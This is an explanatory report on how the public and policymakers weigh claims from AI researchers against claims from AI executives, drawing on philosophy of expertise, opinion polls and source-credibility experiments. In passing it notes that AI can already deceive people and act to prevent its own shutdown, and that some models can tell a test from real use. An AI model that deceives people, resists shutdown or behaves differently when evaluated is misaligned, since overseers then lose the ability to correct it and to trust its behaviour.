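# How the public and policymakers decide whether to trust AI researchers or AI executives

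## Who is speaking, what they claim, and why outsiders have to take someone's word

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Much of what the public hears about these systems comes from the researchers who build or study them and the executives who run the companies. They tell legislators, journalists and customers what the systems can do, how dangerous they may become and how carefully the companies handle them. When researchers and executives disagree, a senator or a school principal has to decide whom to believe without being able to test the claims.

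Surveys and experiments can show how people decide whether to trust AI researchers or executives. Philosophers of knowledge have written a good deal about the older problem of how to make that decision well. A few terms are necessary for discussing both.

### Researchers and executives

In this report, a researcher is someone whose main work is technical AI research. Company researchers work for AI developers, and outside researchers work at universities, nonprofits or government bodies. An executive directs an AI company and is responsible for its commercial results. Founders and chief executives count as executives even if they trained as scientists.

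Several AI executives began as researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder (*Form S-1*, 2026), trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before starting the company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Both can follow a technical argument about their own products, and both have investors or a parent company to satisfy. Conversely, a chief scientist may spend most of the week hiring people and dividing up computing power, and a company researcher may own enough shares to care about the company's valuation as much as a vice president does. Listeners therefore have to look beyond the label "researcher" or "executive" to find out what a speaker knows and stands to gain.

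### Why most claims are beyond an outsider's reach

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described how little a layperson can be able to check an expert's claim. The layperson has not done the inquiry behind it, is not competent to do so, and perhaps never could be. They cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig used himself as an example, because he believed in relativity but could not read the books that supported it.

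Physicists could check one another's work on relativity. Claims about AI are harder to check, because even the specialists only partly understand the systems they have built. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to, researchers often cannot trace how a given input to a model leads to its output. What a model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numerical parameters. No one can yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behavior, though mature safety-critical industries often have to provide that kind of assurance.

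Bengio and the other contributors describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use. A legislator could therefore read test scores correctly and still misjudge the product.

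Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they often publish little of this. The leading companies also have stronger systems in house than any they have released. Outsiders cannot build a copy to study instead, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as security and protecting intellectual property, but that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a license.

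*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how much AI developers disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed between the two editions, so the size of the drop means little and the 40-point average is more informative.

Some laws now require AI companies to disclose more about risk. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places its fullest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It must also send a state emergency office summaries of its assessments of the risks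 from models in internal use, but these are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders therefore learn more than before, but mostly from the company's own account.

Nobody can yet check claims about the future. Bengio and the other contributors considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically, so lawmakers can rule out very little. Lawmakers also face what the contributors call an "evidence dilemma", because rules introduced too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting too long for proof leaves people exposed in the meantime.

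### Deference, and how much of it

Deference means believing a claim, wholly or partly, because of who makes it rather than because one has checked it. Hardwig argued that this is often the rational choice, because a person who insisted on working out everything alone would end up with crude, untested beliefs. On this view, a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are.

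The argument for deferring to experts is weakest when they disagree. Hardwig held that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to the experts he acknowledges, but he left the question of what to do when they conflict to a footnote, calling it an "often excruciating practical problem." Such conflict is the usual situation in AI. The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed the problem in *Experts* (2001). A novice cannot believe both of two rival experts and has no knowledge of the subject to help choose between them, but can still look for evidence about the experts themselves. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can ask whether each witness was really at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is.

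Calibrated deference means giving a speaker's claim as much weight as that speaker's reliability on that kind of claim warrants. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can help an amateur break into a bank's computers, and then hears a speaker announce that it can. The speaker would make this announcement 80 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. The listener should then raise their estimate to 67 percent, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If the speaker would make the announcement 40 percent of the time even when it was false, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent. If the speaker would make it equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 20 percent, however eminent the speaker is. Nobody has such exact percentages, but listeners can still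 ask how much likelier the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

### Four kinds of claim

Whether to trust a speaker depends heavily on the subject of the claim, because the same person can be an excellent source on one subject and a poor one on another.

The first kind of claim is about present capabilities, such as that a model can write working attack code. The people who ran the tests know most, and before release they are mainly company researchers. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or checks its safety claims, may get early access, and any outside researcher can try the model once it is public. An executive often learns the result second-hand. Hardwig allows for such chains of authority, in which a listener trusts one person's judgment that another person has good reasons, but he adds that someone at the end of the chain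 must have the evidence. When a chief executive describes what a model can do, listeners can therefore fairly ask who has that evidence.

Nobody has seen the events a forecast describes, but company staff have a head start in predicting them because they can see systems that the public cannot, and executives know what their companies plan to spend. That advantage probably shrinks for forecasts ten years ahead. Forecasts about jobs or elections also depend on economics and politics, in which an AI researcher may be as much a novice as anyone. However, outsiders may be able to check a forecast later. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot determine, from exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check either when the expert makes them or later. A novice cannot judge today whether "AI will do most of the work of junior accountants by 2028", but in 2029 they can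 look at what junior accountants are doing. Risk claims are statements about what AI systems can do, will do or might cause, and they include both capability claims and forecasts.

A conduct claim is a statement about how an AI company behaves, such as whether it tests its models as it says it does. Outsiders struggle to judge these claims mainly because they can't see the evidence. Most adults could understand a memo that cancels a safety test if they were shown it. Executives have the widest view because they see budgets, contracts and board papers. A company researcher knows what one team did, sometimes in detail that could damage the company, but may know little about other teams. Even an eminent outside researcher often knows no more about a company's conduct than a newspaper reader does.

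Finally, there are claims about what society should do, such as that governments should license large models. These claims are partly factual: how likely the harm is, whether a license would reduce it and what the license would cost. Researchers can speak to some of these questions, and economists and lawyers to others. The claims also depend on values, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit and who should bear it, and technical expertise gives no special authority on those. Bengio and the other contributors to the safety report respected this distinction by making no specific policy recommendations and noting that views of acceptable risk may differ between regions. Speakers in public debate regularly ignore it, often within one sentence ("the model can do this, so Congress must do that"). A listener can defer to the speaker on the first half of that sentence without deferring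 on the second.

### What each side stands to gain

A vested interest is something the speaker gains if the listener believes the claim, such as money, status, looser rules or support for a cause. For example, the head of a firm that sells essay-marking software might tell a school board that the software marks as fairly as teachers do. If the board believes it, the firm sells 400 licenses. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance* that such a mismatch of interests gives the listener some reason for skepticism but does not show that the expert is deceiving anyone. In the arithmetic above, an interest raises the chance that the speaker would make the claim even if it were false.

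Executives gain from investment, sales and favorable rules, which sometimes gives them a reason to play down danger. Current and former OpenAI employees wrote in a 2024 open letter, which a California State Assembly committee later quoted, that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." But executives can also gain from raising alarm. When they warn that a product is dangerously powerful, they also tell investors that it is powerful, and the warning may lead to rules that suit the company. In regulatory capture, rules come to serve the companies that they should restrain. Suppose a ministry lets the largest essay-marking firm draft the safety standard for its industry, and the standard requires a $2 million audit that only this firm can afford. The firm's smaller rivals close, and its own software is no safer.

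Executives' statements are good evidence even though public trust in AI companies is low, because executives see the whole company and the law can punish them or their companies for false statements. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue the company and the officers who sign the filing over material falsehoods in it. AGORA's text of SB 53 bans AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

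The California ban may not deter companies much. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The ban could also discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a company's safest course is now to avoid the subject altogether. If that is right, liability makes executives' statements somewhat more reliable but their silence harder to interpret.

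The best reason to listen to researchers is that they know the systems at first hand, but their view may be narrow, and they have interests too. Company researchers often hold shares. By August 2026 OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Earlier sales had come to $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. These sums cover all staff, with no separate figure for researchers, but former employees were among the sellers, so people who leave can still have money in the company. At Anthropic, employees sold less stock in early 2026 than investors had reportedly offered to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after the public offering. Anyone who kept shares for that reason has a direct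 stake in what the public believes about Anthropic.

Outside researchers may own no such shares and still have something at stake. Some run ventures of their own. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, lists Bengio as professor at the Université de Montréal, scientific adviser to the research institute Mila and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Such a nonprofit can expect more support if people take AI's dangers seriously. A skeptic who has spent a decade calling those dangers overblown has a reputation to protect, which may matter to them as much as a grant. Others want to slow AI down or spread its benefits quickly, and would like the evidence to support their cause.

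Nearly everyone has some interest, so listeners tend to look for moments when a speaker goes against it. People often take a statement against interest as more sincere because it would harm the speaker if believed. For example, the head of the essay-marking firm might tell the school board that the software gives unfairly low marks to pupils who are still learning English, and lose the order. But the listener has to be sure that the statement would really harm the speaker. A small admission can make people trust a larger claim, and a warning about how powerful a product is may also advertise it.

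A costly signal is an act, such as giving up pay or shares, that someone would be unlikely to perform if they did not believe their own claim. Suppose an engineer at the same firm resigns two months before she would receive $300,000 in shares, and says she is leaving because the software is unfit for use in schools. Her resignation is evidence that she believes this, though much weaker evidence if a competitor has promised to make up the money. Even without such a promise, she could be wrong about the software, since she may have seen only her own team's work on it.

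## What surveys show about whom people trust on AI

Americans trust independent scientists more than they trust AI companies or the people who run them. Polls conducted for an AI company, a forum with industry sponsors and a nonprofit that criticizes the industry have all found this. There is much less evidence about trust in company researchers, because pollsters usually ask about scientists outside the companies or about AI scientists in general.

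### Trust to inform, to decide and to act responsibly

Pollsters use "trust" to mean different things. Trust to inform means expecting someone to give accurate information or sound advice. Trust to decide means accepting that someone should set the rules or choose how to build and use AI. Trust to act responsibly means expecting someone to use the power they already have well. A parent might believe what a vaccine maker's chemist says about side effects, want the health ministry to decide which children get the vaccine, and doubt that the company would recall a bad batch promptly.

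Only trust to inform is close to deference. A voter can think that executives know more about AI than anyone in Congress and still want Congress to make the rules, because voters can remove its members. A low score for executives as decision-makers is therefore weak evidence that people disbelieve what executives tell them about a model. Trust to act responsibly is more relevant to claims about a company's own conduct. Someone who expects a company to cut corners probably won't believe it when it says it tests its models.

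### Who should make decisions about AI

In the largest survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025, for a series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Fifteen percent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. State and local government got 19 percent, the federal government and international bodies 20 percent each, and independent experts 43 percent.

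With a sample this large, the margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, so the question's wording is a bigger concern than sampling error. "Independent" is a favorable word, and none of the other institutions on the list was given one. Respondents also had to imagine who the experts were.

Anthropic paid for the survey. Publishing the finding that people distrust AI companies seems to go against its interests. But the finding that people prefer independent experts also supports the policy proposals Anthropic points to in the same announcement, which include mandatory independent safety testing.

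The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults online on May 27–30, 2026, for the Washington AI Network, a forum for government, industry and other groups. Sponsors of the network's 2026 gala included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54 percent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47 percent for the general public, 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. Thirteen percent trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34 percent trusted them "not at all". The 13 percent is not comparable with the 54 percent for scientists, which also includes people who answered "some".

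How much trust AI executives receive in surveys depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When Morning Consult asked whose judgment on AI regulation people would trust more, 26 percent chose an AI company's chief executive, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, and 40 percent were not sure. In Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), 541 registered voters said on June 3–4 whom they trusted most to make decisions about technology policy, including AI. Only 7 percent chose "big tech executives", while 28 percent chose state governments, 24 percent chose the federal government, and 41 percent were not sure. A group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies published that poll, and the voters had just rated five technology executives, most of them unpopular.

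Many people choose shared control of AI when surveys offer it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults for the research organization RAND in March and April 2025. They asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked an arrangement, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Public-private partnerships include companies, so some people who would not leave AI to companies alone would accept them as partners.

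### Where people would turn for guidance on safety

In the survey closest to measuring deference, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults online whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The survey ran from September 29 to October 5, 2025. AI researchers at universities ranked first. International bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists were also among the most trusted sources. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

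The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to steer AI away from large-scale risks, sponsored the survey. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives a combined figure: 69 percent of respondents included AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most. Companies and their leaders scored "significantly lower". In the same article, the institute accuses many AI companies of hampering efforts to create meaningful guardrails. Respondents also read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks". If they read it before the question about trust, as the order of the published results suggests, it may have reduced support for the companies. But Anthropic and the Washington AI Network, whose interests differ from the institute's, found the same order of preference.

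The bigger problem for comparing researchers with executives is that Bryson Gillette grouped "AI company executives and engineers" in one answer option, so a person who trusted OpenAI's engineers but not its chief executive had no way to say so.

### Knowledge and use pull in different directions

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. The 24 percent who gave 12 to 16 correct answers trusted university researchers most, though 26 percent of this group trusted nobody. The 15 percent who gave seven or fewer trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers and the company "executives and engineers" about equally. These low scorers most often chose technology companies to decide how to develop advanced AI, while the high scorers most often chose international scientific organizations.

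The knowledge score may partly measure worry about AI, so the result may not mean that knowledge makes people wary of companies. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Both claims have support in research, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to have heard of them.

In the same survey, frequent users and people who called themselves advanced or expert held views closer to those of the low scorers and were more open to company involvement. Self-assessment seems to be a poor guide to knowledge. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 5,154 US adults judged 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate in July 2026. They averaged 48 percent correct, about what guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49 percent, yet 82 percent of them said they understood the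 basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all adults.

In several surveys, heavy AI users tended to trust AI companies more. The Washington AI Network found that the 18 percent of adults who used AI several times a day trusted an AI chief executive over Congress on regulation, by 44 percent to 34. Just Capital (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults on August 18, 2026, and found that 29 percent of daily users wanted an industry coalition to oversee AI, compared with 18 percent of all adults. Anthropic's heaviest users trusted every institution more than other people did, including AI companies, but 74 percent still wanted government involved in AI, about the same as the national 71 percent. These surveys don't show whether using AI creates trust or whether trusting people use AI more.

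### Nine executives and the problem of unfamiliar names

In August 2026 CNBC published a Generation Lab poll on nine technology leaders. The sample was 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 (Lahiri, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*). The question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). Respondents chose "trust" or "don't trust" for each leader.

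TechSpot reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI got 31 percent, Elon Musk 30 and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 29. Jensen Huang of Nvidia came next, followed by Sundar Pichai of Google with 26 percent and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with 24. Peter Thiel, chairman of the data company Palantir, and Alex Karp, its chief executive, came last with 21 and 19 percent.

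The difference between Amodei and Pichai is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of this size. One might have expected Amodei to do better, since he came from AI research and runs a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Young adults may not care about that background, or many of them may never have heard of him.

The poll's design makes the second explanation hard to rule out. The published "trust" and "don't trust" shares for each executive add up to 100 percent, so people who did not recognize a name seem to have had no way to say so. Many of them presumably answered "don't trust", since it is reasonable not to trust someone you don't know.

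In 2025, Public Policy Polling asked voters for their opinion of several executives and offered "not sure" as an answer. Thirteen percent were not sure about Zuckerberg, 28 percent about Pichai and 36 percent about Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT, the best-known AI product. The poll did not include Amodei, but voters are probably no more likely to have an opinion of him than of Altman.

Excluding respondents who were unsure changes the ranking. Among voters who had an opinion, 24 percent viewed Pichai favorably, 22 percent Altman and 17 percent Zuckerberg, whereas Zuckerberg ranked ahead of Pichai in the CNBC poll. The difference is consistent with unfamiliarity lowering Pichai's score in the CNBC poll, in which case it would have lowered Amodei's at least as much. The comparison is rough because the polls were a year apart, one covered voters of all ages and the other only young adults,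 and a favorable opinion is not the same as trust on AI. A pollster could easily check this explanation by first asking respondents whether they had heard of each person.

Many people know little about who is in charge of AI. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quinnipiac University asked 1,562 US adults by telephone on April 3–7, 2025, whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent their interests. Five percent said yes, 37 percent said no, and 54 percent said they did not know enough to say.

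The best evidence on whether people trust companies, as opposed to individuals, to act responsibly on AI comes from the Pew Research Center. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 experts who had been authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences. Fifty-nine percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty percent of the experts at universities held this view, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

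Experts at companies may be more confident than those at universities because they see precautions that outsiders miss, because people rarely take jobs at companies they distrust, or because being paid by the industry makes them less critical. Even so, nearly four in ten experts working in the industry lacked confidence in it. More recently, Gallup (2026) found that the American public was less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

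### How people rate AI scientists

Survey respondents have so far rated AI researchers favorably, but mostly when pollsters used flattering labels such as "independent" or compared them with companies. Researchers' ratings are lower when pollsters compare them with other scientists.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, measured five factors in how people see scientists. Credibility covers qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. Prudence includes whether scientists' work causes unintended consequences. Unbiasedness is whether scientists keep their biases out of their work. Self-correction is whether the field catches mistakes, prevents fraud and takes responsibility. Benefit is whether the work helps the country and the respondent. Members of a national probability panel of US adults rated 13 statements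 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They rated climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716).

AI scientists had the lowest overall score in both years. These are the average ratings for six of the 13 statements, with higher numbers more favorable:

| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
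|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low overall score mainly to fear of unintended consequences, which received the worst rating of all. The gap between AI scientists and climate scientists was also widest on this measure. But compared with scientists in general, AI scientists trailed by slightly more on trustworthiness and personal benefit than on unintended consequences, and by just as much on shared values. The gap in competence was only about half as large. People seem fairly sure that AI scientists know their subject, but much less sure that AI scientists share their values.

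These ratings are compatible with university researchers' lead in the survey for the Future of Life Institute. That lead means only that respondents preferred university researchers to companies and journalists, and a fifth of respondents rejected all of them. Walter and colleagues asked about "AI scientists" without saying where they worked, so some people may have pictured a professor and others an engineer at Google. The surveys also asked different questions, and a person can reasonably ask a nuclear physicist how dangerous a leak is while thinking that physicists should have been more careful about building reactors.

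Politics had little to do with how people rated AI scientists in 2025. Liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the overall five-point scale. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology explained 2 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 17 percent for scientists in general and 31 percent for climate scientists.

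This may not last. Rutgers researchers found in late 2024 that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and found that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties were only five points apart on whether AI's effect on the country would be negative. Both surveys measured views of the technology and its regulation, and views of the scientists may not have changed in the same way.

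### Staff and leaders of the same organization

Trust in scientists and trust in their organizations' leaders have been compared directly for public health, but not for AI. On February 3–17, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,650 US adults about two groups at agencies like the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: the career scientists and the leaders. The question was how confident people were that each group gave the public trustworthy information about public health. Sixty-seven percent were confident in the scientists and 43 percent in the leaders. Eighteen percent were "very confident" in the scientists and 5 percent in the leaders.

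This question is about whom people trust to inform them, and the answers show that people can think well of an organization's scientists while distrusting those who direct them. The scientists scored higher than the agencies, which got between 60 and 62 percent.

Some of the 24-point gap probably reflects the particular leaders in office. The agencies answered to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, and 38 percent of respondents had confidence in him. Fifty-four percent said they had been confident in Anthony Fauci, a scientist and the former head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Career scientists led Fauci by 13 points.

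No published survey appears to have asked the same question about an AI company. It would be easy to write: "How confident are you that researchers at AI companies give the public trustworthy information about AI?", followed by the same question about the companies' leaders. The low scores for chief executives suggest that researchers would come out ahead. The lead might be smaller than in public health, because career scientists at a government agency do not own shares in it, and because AI scientists start from a lower level of trust. An AI company's leaders may also have been its best-known researchers, which makes the distinction harder for respondents to draw. [How people react when they learn about a speaker's job and interests is a matter for experiments on source credibility.]

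### Outside the United States

Trust in AI companies varies by country. Morning Consult's tracking, presented in Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report*, shows that AI is among the least trusted industries in the United States, while trust is stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports figures from the public relations firm Edelman showing that trust in technology companies as a whole fell by 3 percentage points worldwide going into 2026. It rose in only a few countries, including China.

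Americans had less trust in their own government to regulate AI than people in any other country surveyed, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap*. Some Americans may therefore choose independent experts mainly because they dislike the alternatives. People in a country with a trusted regulator might answer Anthropic's question quite differently.

In Europe, a survey by Verian Group for the European Commission found that 84 percent of respondents agreed that AI and robots need careful management, Lahiri reports. More than 60 percent of Europeans felt uninformed about the risks of using AI in scientific research. These surveys cover industries, governments and the technology, and they do not show whether people outside the United States trust AI researchers more than AI executives.

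### Whether researchers worry about the same things as the public

The consequences of trusting researchers for guidance depend on what researchers think. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 people around the world who had written AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and the results were published in March 2026, so the answers predate two years of rapid progress.

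One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse with 10, misinformation with 9 and jobs with 7. Only 3 percent named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive.

The 3 percent depends partly on how the answers were sorted. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (2 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent). Including all of them would bring the total to about 12 percent at most. The question also asked for a single greatest worry, not the chance of each outcome, so a researcher who thought extinction had a 5 percent chance could still have answered "misinformation".

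The result is more useful as evidence about whose views get heard. A legislator who listens only to the most prominent speakers on extinction risk, whether scientists or executives, will get a poor idea of the concerns most researchers raise unprompted.

The researchers agreed closely with the British public when choosing harms from a list. O'Donovan and colleagues took the public's views from a 2023 government survey. Both groups put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. But 9 percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. The comparison is loose because the sample of researchers was global and the sample of the public was British.

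McClain and colleagues asked the public and AI experts in the United States the same questions, and also found agreement on some dangers. Sixty-six percent of the public and 70 percent of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. But 56 percent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25 percent of experts. Job loss was also the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64 percent. A worker who deferred to AI experts on everything would therefore worry less about losing work, even though economists may know more about that subject than AI researchers do.

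About 77 percent of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed worked at universities or research organizations. Those who worked at firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. So when someone says that "AI researchers" are relaxed about a danger, it helps to know how many of them work for companies and whether they study that danger.

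## What experiments show about how people judge a speaker

Polls record what people think of scientists and chief executives in general, but not whether a speaker's job changes how people judge a particular claim. Psychologists can test that by giving everyone the same message and changing only the speaker's name or description. They have done so for about 75 years, mostly on subjects other than AI.

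### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale undergraduates read short articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. At the end of the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the name of the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Beforehand, 94 percent of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 percent had rated Pravda trustworthy. Each article had a version arguing yes and a version arguing no, and either source could appear under either version.

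The students had given their own opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated national survey. After the reading, Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student had moved toward the article's position and subtracted those in which a student had moved away. The net shift was 23.0 percent of cases for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. On submarines, it was 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. But trusted sources did not do better on every subject. On the future of movie theaters, a gossip columnist had a slightly larger net shift than Fortune magazine.

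Students answered 84 percent of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82 percent after reading a distrusted one, so distrust barely affected how much they learned. They understood the argument from Pravda but did not accept it.

The students' existing opinions mattered about as much as the names did. Students who already agreed with an article but distrusted its source thought the facts justified its conclusion in 51 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for students who trusted the source but did not already agree.

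Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net shift had fallen to about 12 percent, while that of the distrusted sources had risen to 14 percent. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting an argument with the person who made it, so they forget their reason for rejecting the argument before they forget the argument itself.

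Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and later researchers found the sleeper effect weaker and less dependable than this result implied. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 review concluded that the effect occurs reliably under some conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it. A legislative aide who studies a company's claim closely before a hearing on AI might discount it in March, then repeat it in April without remembering where it came from. Hovland and Weiss expected the effect to disappear when people cannot think of the issue without thinking of the speaker, which would make it less likely with a famous executive.

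### Expected and unexpected messages

Trust in a source also depends on what the source says. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment on this by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978). Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of making the company change its waste disposal at once, despite the financial risk to it.

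Some participants learned that the candidate had past ties either to industry or to environmental groups. A candidate with an environmental past might have what the three psychologists called a knowledge bias, meaning his background had given him a slanted picture of the facts. Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism. A candidate speaking to environmentalists might have a reporting bias, meaning he was unwilling to say what he really thought.

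The speech persuaded participants less when it matched what they expected from the candidate's past or his audience. They attributed what he said to his background or his wish to please rather than to the state of the river. When he said the opposite of what they expected, they thought the facts were the most likely reason. Participants who suspected that his background had biased his view of the facts (a knowledge bias) considered him sincere but wrong, while those who suspected that he was saying what his audience wanted to hear (a reporting bias) considered him insincere.

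Wood then tried to extend the finding to 288 women at the University of Massachusetts, who read an interview with a student about restricting pornography on campus. The results support the theory only weakly. The paper is inconsistent about which messages changed more opinions (expected ones in the results section, unexpected ones in the discussion), and neither kind differed reliably from a message by a student whose background the women did not know. The women rated the student as less biased when he took an unexpected position, but they remembered fewer of his arguments than women who knew nothing about him. Wood thought that once they had decided he was unbiased, they paid less attention to what he said. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found better recall after unexpected messages, but on subjects that mattered more to the participants. So a surprising speaker may get less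 scrutiny, at least from people who don't care much about the issue.

Industry advisers, too, can apparently seem more legitimate when they give unexpected advice. Árvai, Gray and colleagues (2020) found that people saw industry-dominated science advisory boards as legitimate only when the boards recommended stricter policies on risk.

By the same reasoning, an executive who warns that the company's own AI model is dangerous should persuade listeners who expected reassurance. But listeners who think such warnings help the company sell its product or win favorable regulation will have expected the warning and will discount it.

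### Competence, honesty and good intentions

Listeners judge more than bias. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, developed a questionnaire called the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory to measure how far laypeople think they can depend on an expert for knowledge. People rate the expert on 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, using a seven-point scale. Statistical analysis of answers from two samples, of 237 and 345 people, sorted the pairs into three groups:

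- Expertise covers whether the expert is competent, intelligent, well educated, professional, experienced and qualified.
- Integrity covers whether the expert is sincere, honest, just and fair.
- Benevolence covers whether the expert is moral, ethical, responsible and considerate.

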